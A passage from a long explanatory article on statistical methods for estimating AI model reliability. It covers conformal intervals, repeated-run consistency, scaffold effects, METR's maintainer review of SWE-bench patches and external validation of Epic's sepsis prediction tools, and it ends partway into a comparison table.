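For a 90% interval, k is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the margin is the largest of the nine errors, 16 points. Around a prediction of 86%, the interval runs from 70% to 100%. An 80% interval uses the eighth error and runs from 72% to 100%. A bell curve fitted to the same nine errors would also give a 90% margin of about 16 points, but its hit rate would depend on the errors following a bell curve. The conformal margin, however, depends here on a single task, so if the largest error had been 30 points, the margin would be 30 points too.

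The past errors include sampling noise, so the interval is for the score the firm would measure on a sample of leases about as large as its samples from the other tasks. It is usually wider than an interval for the model's true accuracy would need to be.

The sample size is the number of tasks, however many marked results each one has. If the firm marked 40 results for each of the nine tasks, it has 360 marked results but only nine cases. Marking thousands more results from those tasks would make the nine errors less noisy but wouldn't add a tenth case. Results from one task share whatever makes that task unusual, so they aren't exchangeable with results from a new task.

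*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) applies the same principle to predicting a single result from a new group, such as the share of checklist points that the model's answer for one lease will meet. Each past group gets the same total weight, regardless of how many results it contains. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) extend this method in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* to a new group that already has a few results. They use half of those results to adjust the prediction to the group and the other half, along with past groups, to set the margin.

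Their guarantee holds only if a group's size is unrelated to its results, so it would fail if the firm had marked more answers on the tasks where the model did badly. Their method also sets the margin using only past groups that have more results than the new one. If the firm had 40 marked leases and 40 results for each past task, no past task would qualify, so the method suits a firm that has marked only a handful of leases.

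### BenchPress's intervals

In the simple version, every prediction gets the same margin. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method for filling gaps in a table of benchmark scores, varies the margin. It uses a neural network to predict the size of each error, then divides each past error by its predicted size. The margin for a new score is the 90th percentile of these ratios multiplied by that score's predicted error. If the percentile is 3 and the predicted error is 4 points, the margin is 12 points. The resulting intervals are about 20 points wide at 80% coverage, 27 at 90% and 35 at 95%.

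These widths treat each published score as a case, so the coverage applies to scores like those in the public table. A private lease test is a new benchmark, and the earlier experiment with only a few known scores on each of 23 benchmarks comes closer to that situation. There, the researchers set the margin for each benchmark from errors on the other 22:

| Models with a known score on the benchmark | Median width of 80% interval |
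|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 25.3 points |
| 15 | 23.3 points |
| 20 | 23.0 points |

Actual coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of 80% in every row. If a firm had run ten older models on its leases and predicted a score of 79% for a new model, its 80% interval would run from about 66% to 92%. The firm could get an interval of similar width by running the new model on about 19 random leases, and it wouldn't have to assume that its lease test resembles popular public benchmarks.

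### Which answers to accept

Conformal prediction can also treat single items as cases. It then gives a rule for which answers the firm can accept and which it should pass to a lawyer, but it doesn't estimate accuracy.

Suppose the model, or a separate predictor such as the one based on demand ratings, gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The firm gives each of its 40 marked leases a score equal to that confidence if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a miss rate of 10%, k is 41 × 0.9 = 36.9, rounded up to 37. The 37th smallest of the 40 scores is the fourth largest, so the cutoff is the confidence of the fourth most confident wrong answer, say 0.88. The firm accepts new answers with a confidence above 0.88 and sends the rest to the lawyer. By the same proof, the chance that a new lease gets an answer that is both accepted and wrong is at most 4/41, just under 10%.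 The confidences don't have to be accurate. If all of them were 0.1 too high, the cutoff would be too, and the firm would accept the same answers.

The 10% is a share of all leases, so if the firm accepts 60% of the answers, up to a sixth of the accepted ones could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among the answers a model gives is more useful, because users can see which questions it has answered.

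### The deferral study

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a rule of this kind with a small model that gives each possible label a probability. The model assigned news articles in 16 African languages to seven topics and judged the sentiment of tweets in 12 languages, plus two it had never seen in training.

For each marked text, the researchers recorded 1 minus the probability of the right label and found the k-th smallest of these values, q. For a new text, they kept every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one label remained, the system used it, and otherwise the text went to a person. The right label is among those kept at least 90% of the time, so at most 10% of all texts can get a wrong automatic label. (Lease extraction has no fixed list of labels, which is why the rule above uses only the confidence in one answer.)

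With just 20 marked texts per language, coverage averaged 90.4%. But it varied between random draws of texts, with a standard deviation of 6 points at 20 texts, 3 at 100 and 2 at 200. People also had more work to do when samples were small. On the news task, they had to handle 17.5% of articles with 20 marked texts per language, compared with 10.9% with all the available texts.

A formula predicts this variation. The proof averages over all the past cases a firm might have drawn. Once it has drawn a particular set, its coverage is fixed at some unknown level, which may be above or below 90%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), that level follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. This gives

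average coverage = (n + 1 − l) / (n + 1)

variance of coverage = l(n + 1 − l) / ( (n + 1)²(n + 2) )

For 20 texts and a 10% miss rate, l is 2, the average is 19/21 = 90.5% and the standard deviation is 6.3 points. The other sample sizes match the study too:

| Marked texts | Average coverage, formula | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 6 points |
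| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 3 points |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 2 points |

The standard deviation of the coverage would be 4.6 percentage points with the firm's 40 leases and 9 points with its nine past tasks. With nine tasks, there is a 13% chance that a nominal 90% interval has an actual coverage below 80%. The *Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 cases, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. A firm could collect that many leases, but it is unlikely to have that many past tasks.

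### When past cases differ from new ones

Vangala and Vangala got these results by combining each language's development and test data and splitting them at random, which makes the cases exchangeable. When they set the thresholds on the released development data and checked them on the released test data, coverage was 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic tweets and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Coverage for all three was 90% with random splits, so the shortfall came from differences between the two released sets.

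If two sets from the same benchmark can differ that much, last year's leases may well differ from a new client's, so the 40 marked leases have to come from the work the model will do. It is also a problem if those leases were written from a few landlords' templates. If the next lease comes from a new landlord, each landlord counts as one case, and the 40 leases may provide only three cases.

A new model that is stronger than all the earlier ones isn't exchangeable with them either. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, face a similar problem when they use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. To collect past errors from predictions of the same kind, they sort the runs by size, fit a curve to the smallest 40%, record its errors on the larger runs, then move the cut up by 5% and repeat. A firm could likewise record how far off it was each time it predicted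 a stronger model's results from those of weaker ones. This is more realistic than using errors from similar models, but the guarantee is no longer exact, because the same run can contribute several errors and the next jump in size may be harder to predict than the previous ones.

Bryant and Liu also warn against the common alternative of refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data and reporting how much its predictions vary. The resulting intervals are too narrow because they account for uncertainty in the curve but not for how far a new result may fall from it.

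### Average coverage

Even when cases are exchangeable, coverage is guaranteed only on average across them. Suppose typed leases make up 90% of the firm's work and poor scans make up the other 10%. Intervals that always contain the true value for typed leases but never for scans would still have 90% coverage overall.

Vangala and Vangala found a milder version of this. When they set one threshold for all languages, coverage of the news articles was 90.2% overall but 77.5% for Somali. A separate threshold for each language brought coverage to at least 89% in every language. The accuracy of the automatic Somali labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but people had to handle 43% of the Somali articles instead of 9.5%.

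A system can stay within an overall limit on wrong answers even when most of its automatic labels are wrong. With the shared threshold, the system automatically labelled only 9.3% of the tweets in Oromo, a language the model had never seen. About two thirds of those labels were wrong, but they made up only 6% of all Oromo tweets, which was within the 10% limit.

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for every kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, this is impossible without further assumptions unless the intervals are infinitely wide on average. No past lease is exactly like the new one, so the data can't rule out that the model fails on that kind of lease.

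A weaker aim is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the leases. A 99% interval achieves this because it misses only 1% of all leases. Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 10%. But 99% intervals need at least 99 cases and are often very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to work for every possible group and every distribution.

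Groups that the firm chooses in advance are much easier to handle. It can set separate margins for typed leases and scans, as the deferral study did for languages, if it has at least nine marked examples of each for 90% coverage. This is rarely possible when each case is a whole task, because the firm would need at least nine past tasks that resemble lease extraction. If it had that many, it would have little need for its other past tasks.

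### Giving past cases different weights

If the new work has a different mix of inputs, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the past cases. Let w be how many times more common a kind of input is in the new work than in the old. Each past error then gets the weight

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

The method assigns the new case's weight to a hypothetical infinite error. The margin is the smallest error at which the weights, added in order from the smallest error up, reach a fraction 1 − α of the total. If every weight w is 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

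The researchers tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals had 90.2% coverage on data with the original mix and 82.2% after the researchers deliberately changed the mix. Coverage was 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the data. Weighting made coverage vary more from trial to trial because it reduces the effective sample size, as it also does when reweighting public scores.

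The method has three requirements. The old data must include the kinds of input found in the new work, the right answer for a given input must not have changed, and the firm must know the weights or be able to estimate them. To estimate the weights, the firm can train a classifier on unmarked files to tell old leases from new ones. If the classifier gives a lease a probability p of being new, its weight is p / (1 − p). This is risky with whole documents, because a letterhead could reveal the client and push p to 1, making the weight infinite. Even with only five measurements per wing section, one type of classifier gave a p of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, and the researchers had to cap it at 0.99. If the clients differ only in the share of leases that have amendments, the firm can compare the two shares instead.

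Suppose 10 of the 40 marked leases have amendments and half of a new client's leases do. An amended lease has a weight w of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and any other lease has a weight of 0.67. The 40 weights add up to 40, so a new amended lease's share of the total weight is 2/42, or about 5%. That is below the 10% miss rate, so the firm can still set a cutoff for accepting answers. If only 5 of the 40 had amendments and 90% of the new client's leases did, an amended lease's weight would be 7.2 and the new lease's share would be 7.2/47.2, or 15%. The cutoff would then be infinite, and every amended lease would go to the lawyer.

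Weights also can't correct for letters that change the notice period if nobody has recorded which leases have them. As before, the firm would have to mark some of the new client's leases to find out.

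## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

The estimates so far are of how many leases the model gets right in a single run on each. If the firm runs the model on the same lease again, the answer may differ. That matters if the firm extracts the same clauses repeatedly, say whenever it rebuilds its database, or if it has to reproduce an answer in a dispute.

### Why an average doesn't determine reliability

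Let p be an item's success rate on a single run. If separate runs of an item are independent, the chance that all of k runs succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the items gives

all-runs reliability = mean of p^k

This is not the same as raising the mean of p to the power k. Suppose the mean is 80%. The success rates could still vary between items in very different ways:

| Success rates of the items | Five runs all succeed | Two runs disagree |
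|---|---|---|
| 80% for every item | 33% | 32% |
| Spread along a Beta(8,2) curve | 40% | 29% |
| 100% for four fifths, 0% for the rest | 80% | 0% |

The Beta(8,2) curve has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For a Beta(α,β) curve, the mean of p^k is a product of k fractions, which for five runs are

8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 × 11/13 × 12/14 = 0.40

The fractions rise from 80% to 86% because each success makes it more likely that the item is an easy one.

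If a model's mean success rate across tasks is 80%, its average chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task is between 33% and 80%. A task with success rate p has a p^5 chance of five successes. The average is lowest when every task has the same success rate, because p^5 curves upward and spreading out the rates raises it. It can't exceed 80% because p^5 is never larger than p.

Running each item once can't distinguish these cases. A randomly drawn item gives a right answer 80% of the time in all three, so a firm with 40 leases would get about 32 right, with the same scatter from sample to sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats an item's score as its expected value plus a random part that changes from run to run. With m for the mean success rate, the variance of a single result splits in the same way:

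m(1 − m) = variance of p between items + mean of p(1 − p) within items

The total variance is 0.16 in every row of the table. It is all within items if the success rate is 80% on every item, and all between items if each item's rate is either 0% or 100%. With one run per item, only the total can be estimated. A second run gives a first estimate of each part, because the share of items on which two runs disagree is twice the within-item variance.

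### Two tasks with the same average

NIST made this split in its February 2026 report, using results from 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Keller and colleagues fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer and treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. This method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

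A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table task, but success rates varied more from one table question to another. With an average of 83%, two runs of the same question could both succeed anywhere from 69% to 83% of the time, and the figure should be higher for the table questions, a difference that the averages don't show.

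The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. The firm's lawyer may likewise be unable to tell from reading the leases which ones the AI model will get wrong.

### Estimating all-runs reliability from a few runs

If the firm has run every lease at least k times, it can estimate all-runs reliability by counting the sets of k runs in which every answer is right. Suppose the model got a lease right in 9 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 126 of them contain only right answers, so the estimate for five runs is 50%. The average of these estimates over the leases is unbiased.

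The alternative of raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, but this method overestimates on average. The error can be enormous when the firm uses a few runs to predict many. An item with an 80% success rate passes all of its first five runs about a third of the time, and the method then predicts a 100% chance of passing all 60 runs, when the true chance is about one in 650,000.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates how success rates vary across all the items. It fits a mixture of one to four Beta curves to the number of successful runs per item, choosing how many curves to use with a criterion that penalises extra ones. For any number of runs, the product of fractions shown earlier gives each curve's all-runs reliability, and the mixture's reliability is the weighted average of these values.

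The researchers tested this on existing results for 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 runs of every item. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics and graduate-level questions. With 10 runs per item, the mixture predicted all-runs reliability over 60 runs with a mean absolute error of 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for raising each observed rate to a power. The simpler method needed about 30 runs per item to match that accuracy. When each item had at least k runs, however, counting was more accurate than the mixture.

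Estimates from a small number of items are still very uncertain. On a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems with five runs each, the 95% intervals for 60-run reliability were 30 points wide on average. The firm's 40 leases would probably give an interval nearly as wide.

Predicting many runs from few also depends heavily on the assumed curve. Items with success rates of 99% and 100% both usually pass all five runs, but their chances of passing all 60 are 55% and 100%. Five runs of each item tell us little about which kind is more common, so the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the estimate. Tironi and colleagues also assume that runs are independent once an item's success rate is known. This assumption could fail if a provider changed the model halfway through a year, because the firm's later runs could all get worse together.

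### The Princeton study of agents

Repeated runs are especially important for agents, which take actions such as changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured them on twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of each task |
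| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy after the change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (average squared error of the confidence) | Agent's stated confidence compared with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | A language model reviews the agent's actions |

The conference paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version, described in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), covered 14. The conference paper uses 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

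Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the observed success rate of each task over its five runs. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails. An agent that fails everything therefore gets a perfect score, so a firm has to read consistency together with accuracy. If every task had a true success rate of 80%, the score would be 0.36 with unlimited runs but would average 0.49 with five, because chance pushes some observed rates toward 100%. The published scores therefore probably overstate agents' consistency somewhat.

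Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because a rare disaster might barely change an average. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Some parts of the average improved more than others. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but rewording the instructions still lowered some models' accuracy. Outcome consistency remained low even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero wherever a model allowed it. Differences in rounding and server load can still change an answer at that setting. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger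 ones or more so.

The overall score includes some things that matter little to the lease firm, such as whether the model takes its steps in the same order each time. Outcome consistency and sensitivity to wording matter more to the firm. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of late 2026. For agents that act on other systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability.

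Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. The mathematics supports this when accuracy is near 100%, since a model with 99% accuracy must succeed on all five runs at least 95% of the time, however its failures are distributed. At the firm's 75% accuracy, five-run reliability could be anywhere from 24% to 75%, so accuracy alone is little help in estimating it.

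### Fixed failures and random ones

Researchers at Princeton University argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks are easier to deal with than failures that move around from run to run. For example, the firm could send every lease that has an amendment to a lawyer. Random failures can be reduced by running the model several times and taking the majority answer, as long as reruns are cheap and have no side effects. If every item has an 80% success rate, a majority of five runs is right 94% of the time. With the Beta(8,2) curve, it is right 91% of the time, and if a fifth of the items always fail and the rest always succeed, it is right 80% of the time, the same as a single run. Rerunning is harder for an agent that issues refunds, because its first run has already moved the money.

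Suppose the firm runs the model five times on each of its 40 leases. The model gets 26 leases right every time and 6 wrong every time. Its results vary on the other 8, where it is right in 20 of 40 runs. Average accuracy is still 75%, and the model gets 65% of the leases right on all five runs. If every lease had the same 75% success rate, the model would be expected to get only 24% of them right on all five runs.

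The firm could send a lease to the lawyer whenever the five answers disagree. This would catch the eight unstable leases but not the six that always fail, if the model repeats the same mistake on them. Those six are 15% of the sample, and someone would have to read them to find the mistakes, because more runs wouldn't reveal them.

### Models, benchmarks and scaffolds

The Princeton researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much the choice of scaffold matters. The study uses 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine agent benchmarks. It counts a model with two reasoning settings as two models.

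Their statistical model predicts the log-odds of success by adding up effects for the benchmark, the task, the model, the scaffold and combinations of these. A combined effect captures, for example, a scaffold that does unusually well on one particular task. The variation divides up as follows:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 29.7% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% |
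| Model | 3.2% |
| Task and scaffold combined | 5.5% |
| Task and model combined | 4.0% |
| Other combinations | 7.0% |
| Remainder | 16.8% |

The model's 3.2% is small because tasks range from trivial to almost impossible, not because models are alike. If an average model has a 75% chance of solving a task, a model one standard deviation better has an 87% chance. The estimated effect of a better scaffold is about the same size but much less certain, since 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Scaffolds also seem to influence which tasks a model solves. The analysis gives an 84% probability that the interaction between task and scaffold is larger than the interaction between task and model.

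The remainder doesn't measure random variation between runs, because the data contain few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, and the log-odds method fixes the size of the remainder in advance. This study therefore complements the Princeton study, which has many repeats but only one scaffold per benchmark. Neither study shows how much changing the scaffold affects consistency.

### Why more tasks may not help

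Hardy and colleagues measure how reliably an evaluation ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

ranking reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance of ranking errors)

Adding tasks reduces only the errors that come from the choice of tasks. Some models suit a particular benchmark or scaffold better than others do, and a larger test with the same benchmark and scaffold repeats that advantage. The study's average effect sizes imply a variance of 0.61 between models. The variance is 0.27 for combinations of model and benchmark, 0.13 for model and scaffold, and 0.30 for all three together. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is therefore at most about

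0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.46

Using nine benchmarks divides both the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the limit to about 0.76. The researchers themselves project a rise from 0.44 to 0.75 for a fixed total number of tasks.

They also measured how well each benchmark, taken separately, ranks models regardless of scaffold. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

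This limit applies to rankings of models in general. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold combinations had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, because an advantage from the scaffold then counts as part of what the test measures. A firm that tests a model inside its own software is testing a fixed combination, so marking more leases makes its result more precise.

### When the firm uses its own scaffold

A public ranking of models may not hold in the firm's software. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely model rankings from two scaffolds match when both use the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

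Accuracy is even less likely to carry over than a ranking. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 10 points doesn't change the ranking, but it could put every model below the firm's required standard. The study's average effect sizes suggest that swapping one scaffold for another typically changes a 75% chance of success on a task to about 34% or 95%. That range is rough, and lease extraction may depend less on the scaffold than web browsing does, but the range is far wider than the 7-point standard error from the firm's 40 leases.

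The firm should therefore compare candidate models and do its repeated runs in the software it will use. If it later changes how the software searches a lease, it can run the same 40 leases again.

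## What deployed systems show

Most experiments so far check predictions against hidden benchmark results, but a few researchers have compared published scores with results from real use, or something close to it. When the two differ, a firm needs to know whether different inputs or a stricter standard of success caused the gap, because reweighting can correct only for the inputs.

### Code that passes tests but not review

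SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reviews the patch before merging it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

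Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. None of the maintainers was told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

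On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test score. The models passed the tests about 56% of the time, and the maintainers would have merged about 21% of their attempts, which the adjustment raises to just over 30%. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% it uses comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. If that figure were 61%, the gap would be about 22 points, and at 75% it would be about 28.

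The maintainers reviewed the same patches that were run through the tests, so different inputs can't explain the gap. Some of their objections were about style or a project's conventions, but they also found patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The stricter standard affected some models more than others. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

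The lease firm could copy METR's use of human patches by mixing some clauses extracted by an experienced colleague into the lawyer's pile. If the lawyer rejected a third of those too, the model's 75% would partly reflect the lawyer's strictness or inconsistency.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. Since then, the software company Cognition has published FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and marking criteria, according to AI Beat (2026). Its second version is part of the Intelligence Index, so that public score now partly reflects the stricter standard.

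### A sepsis warning that fell short

Hospitals have compared published results with local ones for longer than language model users have. Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to many US hospitals, also sells programs that predict medical events from patients' records. These programs are much simpler than language models, but researchers have checked them on hundreds of thousands of patients.

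One deployed system, made by Epic, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version (guessing scores 0.5). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the system flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

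In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. He explains that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. A score that rises only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may rank patients well, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two groups had measured different things.

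However, the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's programs. One of these studies had tested the first sepsis program at nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. That range suggests that differences between hospitals and their patients matter too. The table compares Epic's figures with the outside results for the five programs that more than one study had tested:

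| What the program predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average of outside results | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups, such as patients receiving antibiotics at home, for whom the readmission program was hardly better than guessing.

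### Scores that held up

Epic's figure for the deterioration program was almost exactly right on average, across more than 540,000 patients. But a hospital can't rely on that average, because even within one study the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. Patel and colleagues conclude that a program trained once and used everywhere will do much worse than advertised at some sites.

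The second version of the sepsis program also matched its published figure. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four US health systems, based on 227,091 patient visits recorded after the program went live. The match was probably better because Epic had developed the new version with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, which the researchers also used, and because each health system had adjusted the program to its own past patients before switching it on.

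Even so, a hospital couldn't work out from the published figure where to set the program's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set it at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected.

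The researchers also excluded from the AUROC any patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the program can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases at the four health systems. Excluding them makes the results look better, just as a lease firm's results would look better if it left out every scan its software couldn't read.

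Whether the score held up depends on what counts as one prediction. The program updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated it in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays, without adjusting it to local patients:

- **By patient.** They took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one.
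- **By prediction.** Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The first method does not count false alerts that a sepsis patient received earlier in the stay, although staff would have had to respond to them. Many hospitals also mute alerts for a patient for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts suppressed later, correct ones.

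In the other study, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at four health systems. When they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85, which is 0.04 to 0.07 lower than when they scored by patient. The two studies used different methods and versions of the program, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it occurred in both with the patients and program unchanged within each study.

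### Local validation in medicine

Patel et al. and Wong et al. both advise hospitals to test such programs on their own patients. Patel et al. suggest first running a program with its scores hidden from staff. Epic recommends adjusting its second sepsis program with data from at least 35,000 local visits.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) reports that it recommends local validation. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that hospitals should find out whether developers have tested a tool for the population they serve, and make sure someone tests or tunes it on local data. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance in June 2026, according to Digital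 Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

Federal rules have moved away from requiring disclosure. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including how the developer validated it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*). In October 2026, the US health department finalized a rule that drops this requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The disclosures gave hospitals a published figure to compare with their own results, though they could never replace a local test. They also described the patients the figure was measured on, which a hospital needs to know to judge how different its own patients are.

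### Tests built from a company's own requests

A company that uses language models can build a benchmark from the requests its staff and software send. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how T-Tech did this for an internal platform with more than 200 applications, mostly working in Russian.

Many of the requests were nearly identical, because applications insert new details into the same prompt. A random sample would have been full of near-duplicates, while a sample chosen only for variety would have overrepresented rare requests. The researchers used a compromise:

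1. Replace numbers, identifiers and long pieces of quoted text with placeholders.
2. Group requests that are now almost the same into templates.
3. Within each template, pick requests whose inserted details differ as much as possible.
4. Make the number picked from a template proportional to the square root of its number of requests.

Under the last rule, a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places in the benchmark as one with 100, even though it gets 100 times as much traffic. Rare templates therefore count for more in a plain average than in real use. To find its overall accuracy, a firm can weight each template's results by its share of traffic. For the lease firm, the templates would be landlords' standard leases.

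A language model then sorted the requests by type. It agreed with human annotators 99.6% of the time on classification requests and 90.6% on information extraction. In a second batch from another period, no type's share of requests had changed by more than about three percentage points, so the benchmark did not immediately go out of date.

At first, the researchers had one automatic grader compare pairs of answers to every kind of request. Its agreement with experts was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then chose the grading method by type of request. For classification and extraction, the grader compared answers with a reference answer that another model had written and people had checked. For summaries and other writing, it used a checklist made for each request. Overall agreement rose to 0.85.

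People had to correct about 15% of the reference answers for extraction, compared with 2% for classification. If the lease firm had a model write its reference answers, the lawyer would have to check them. A kappa of 0.85 doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements favour one model, so the firm would still need to subtract the grader's bias as described earlier.

### Whether the rankings changed

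The table compares the models' scores on a public test of difficult Russian prompts with their scores on T-Tech's own test. The two tests use different scales, so only the ranks are comparable.

| Model | Public score | Public rank | T-Tech score | T-Tech rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
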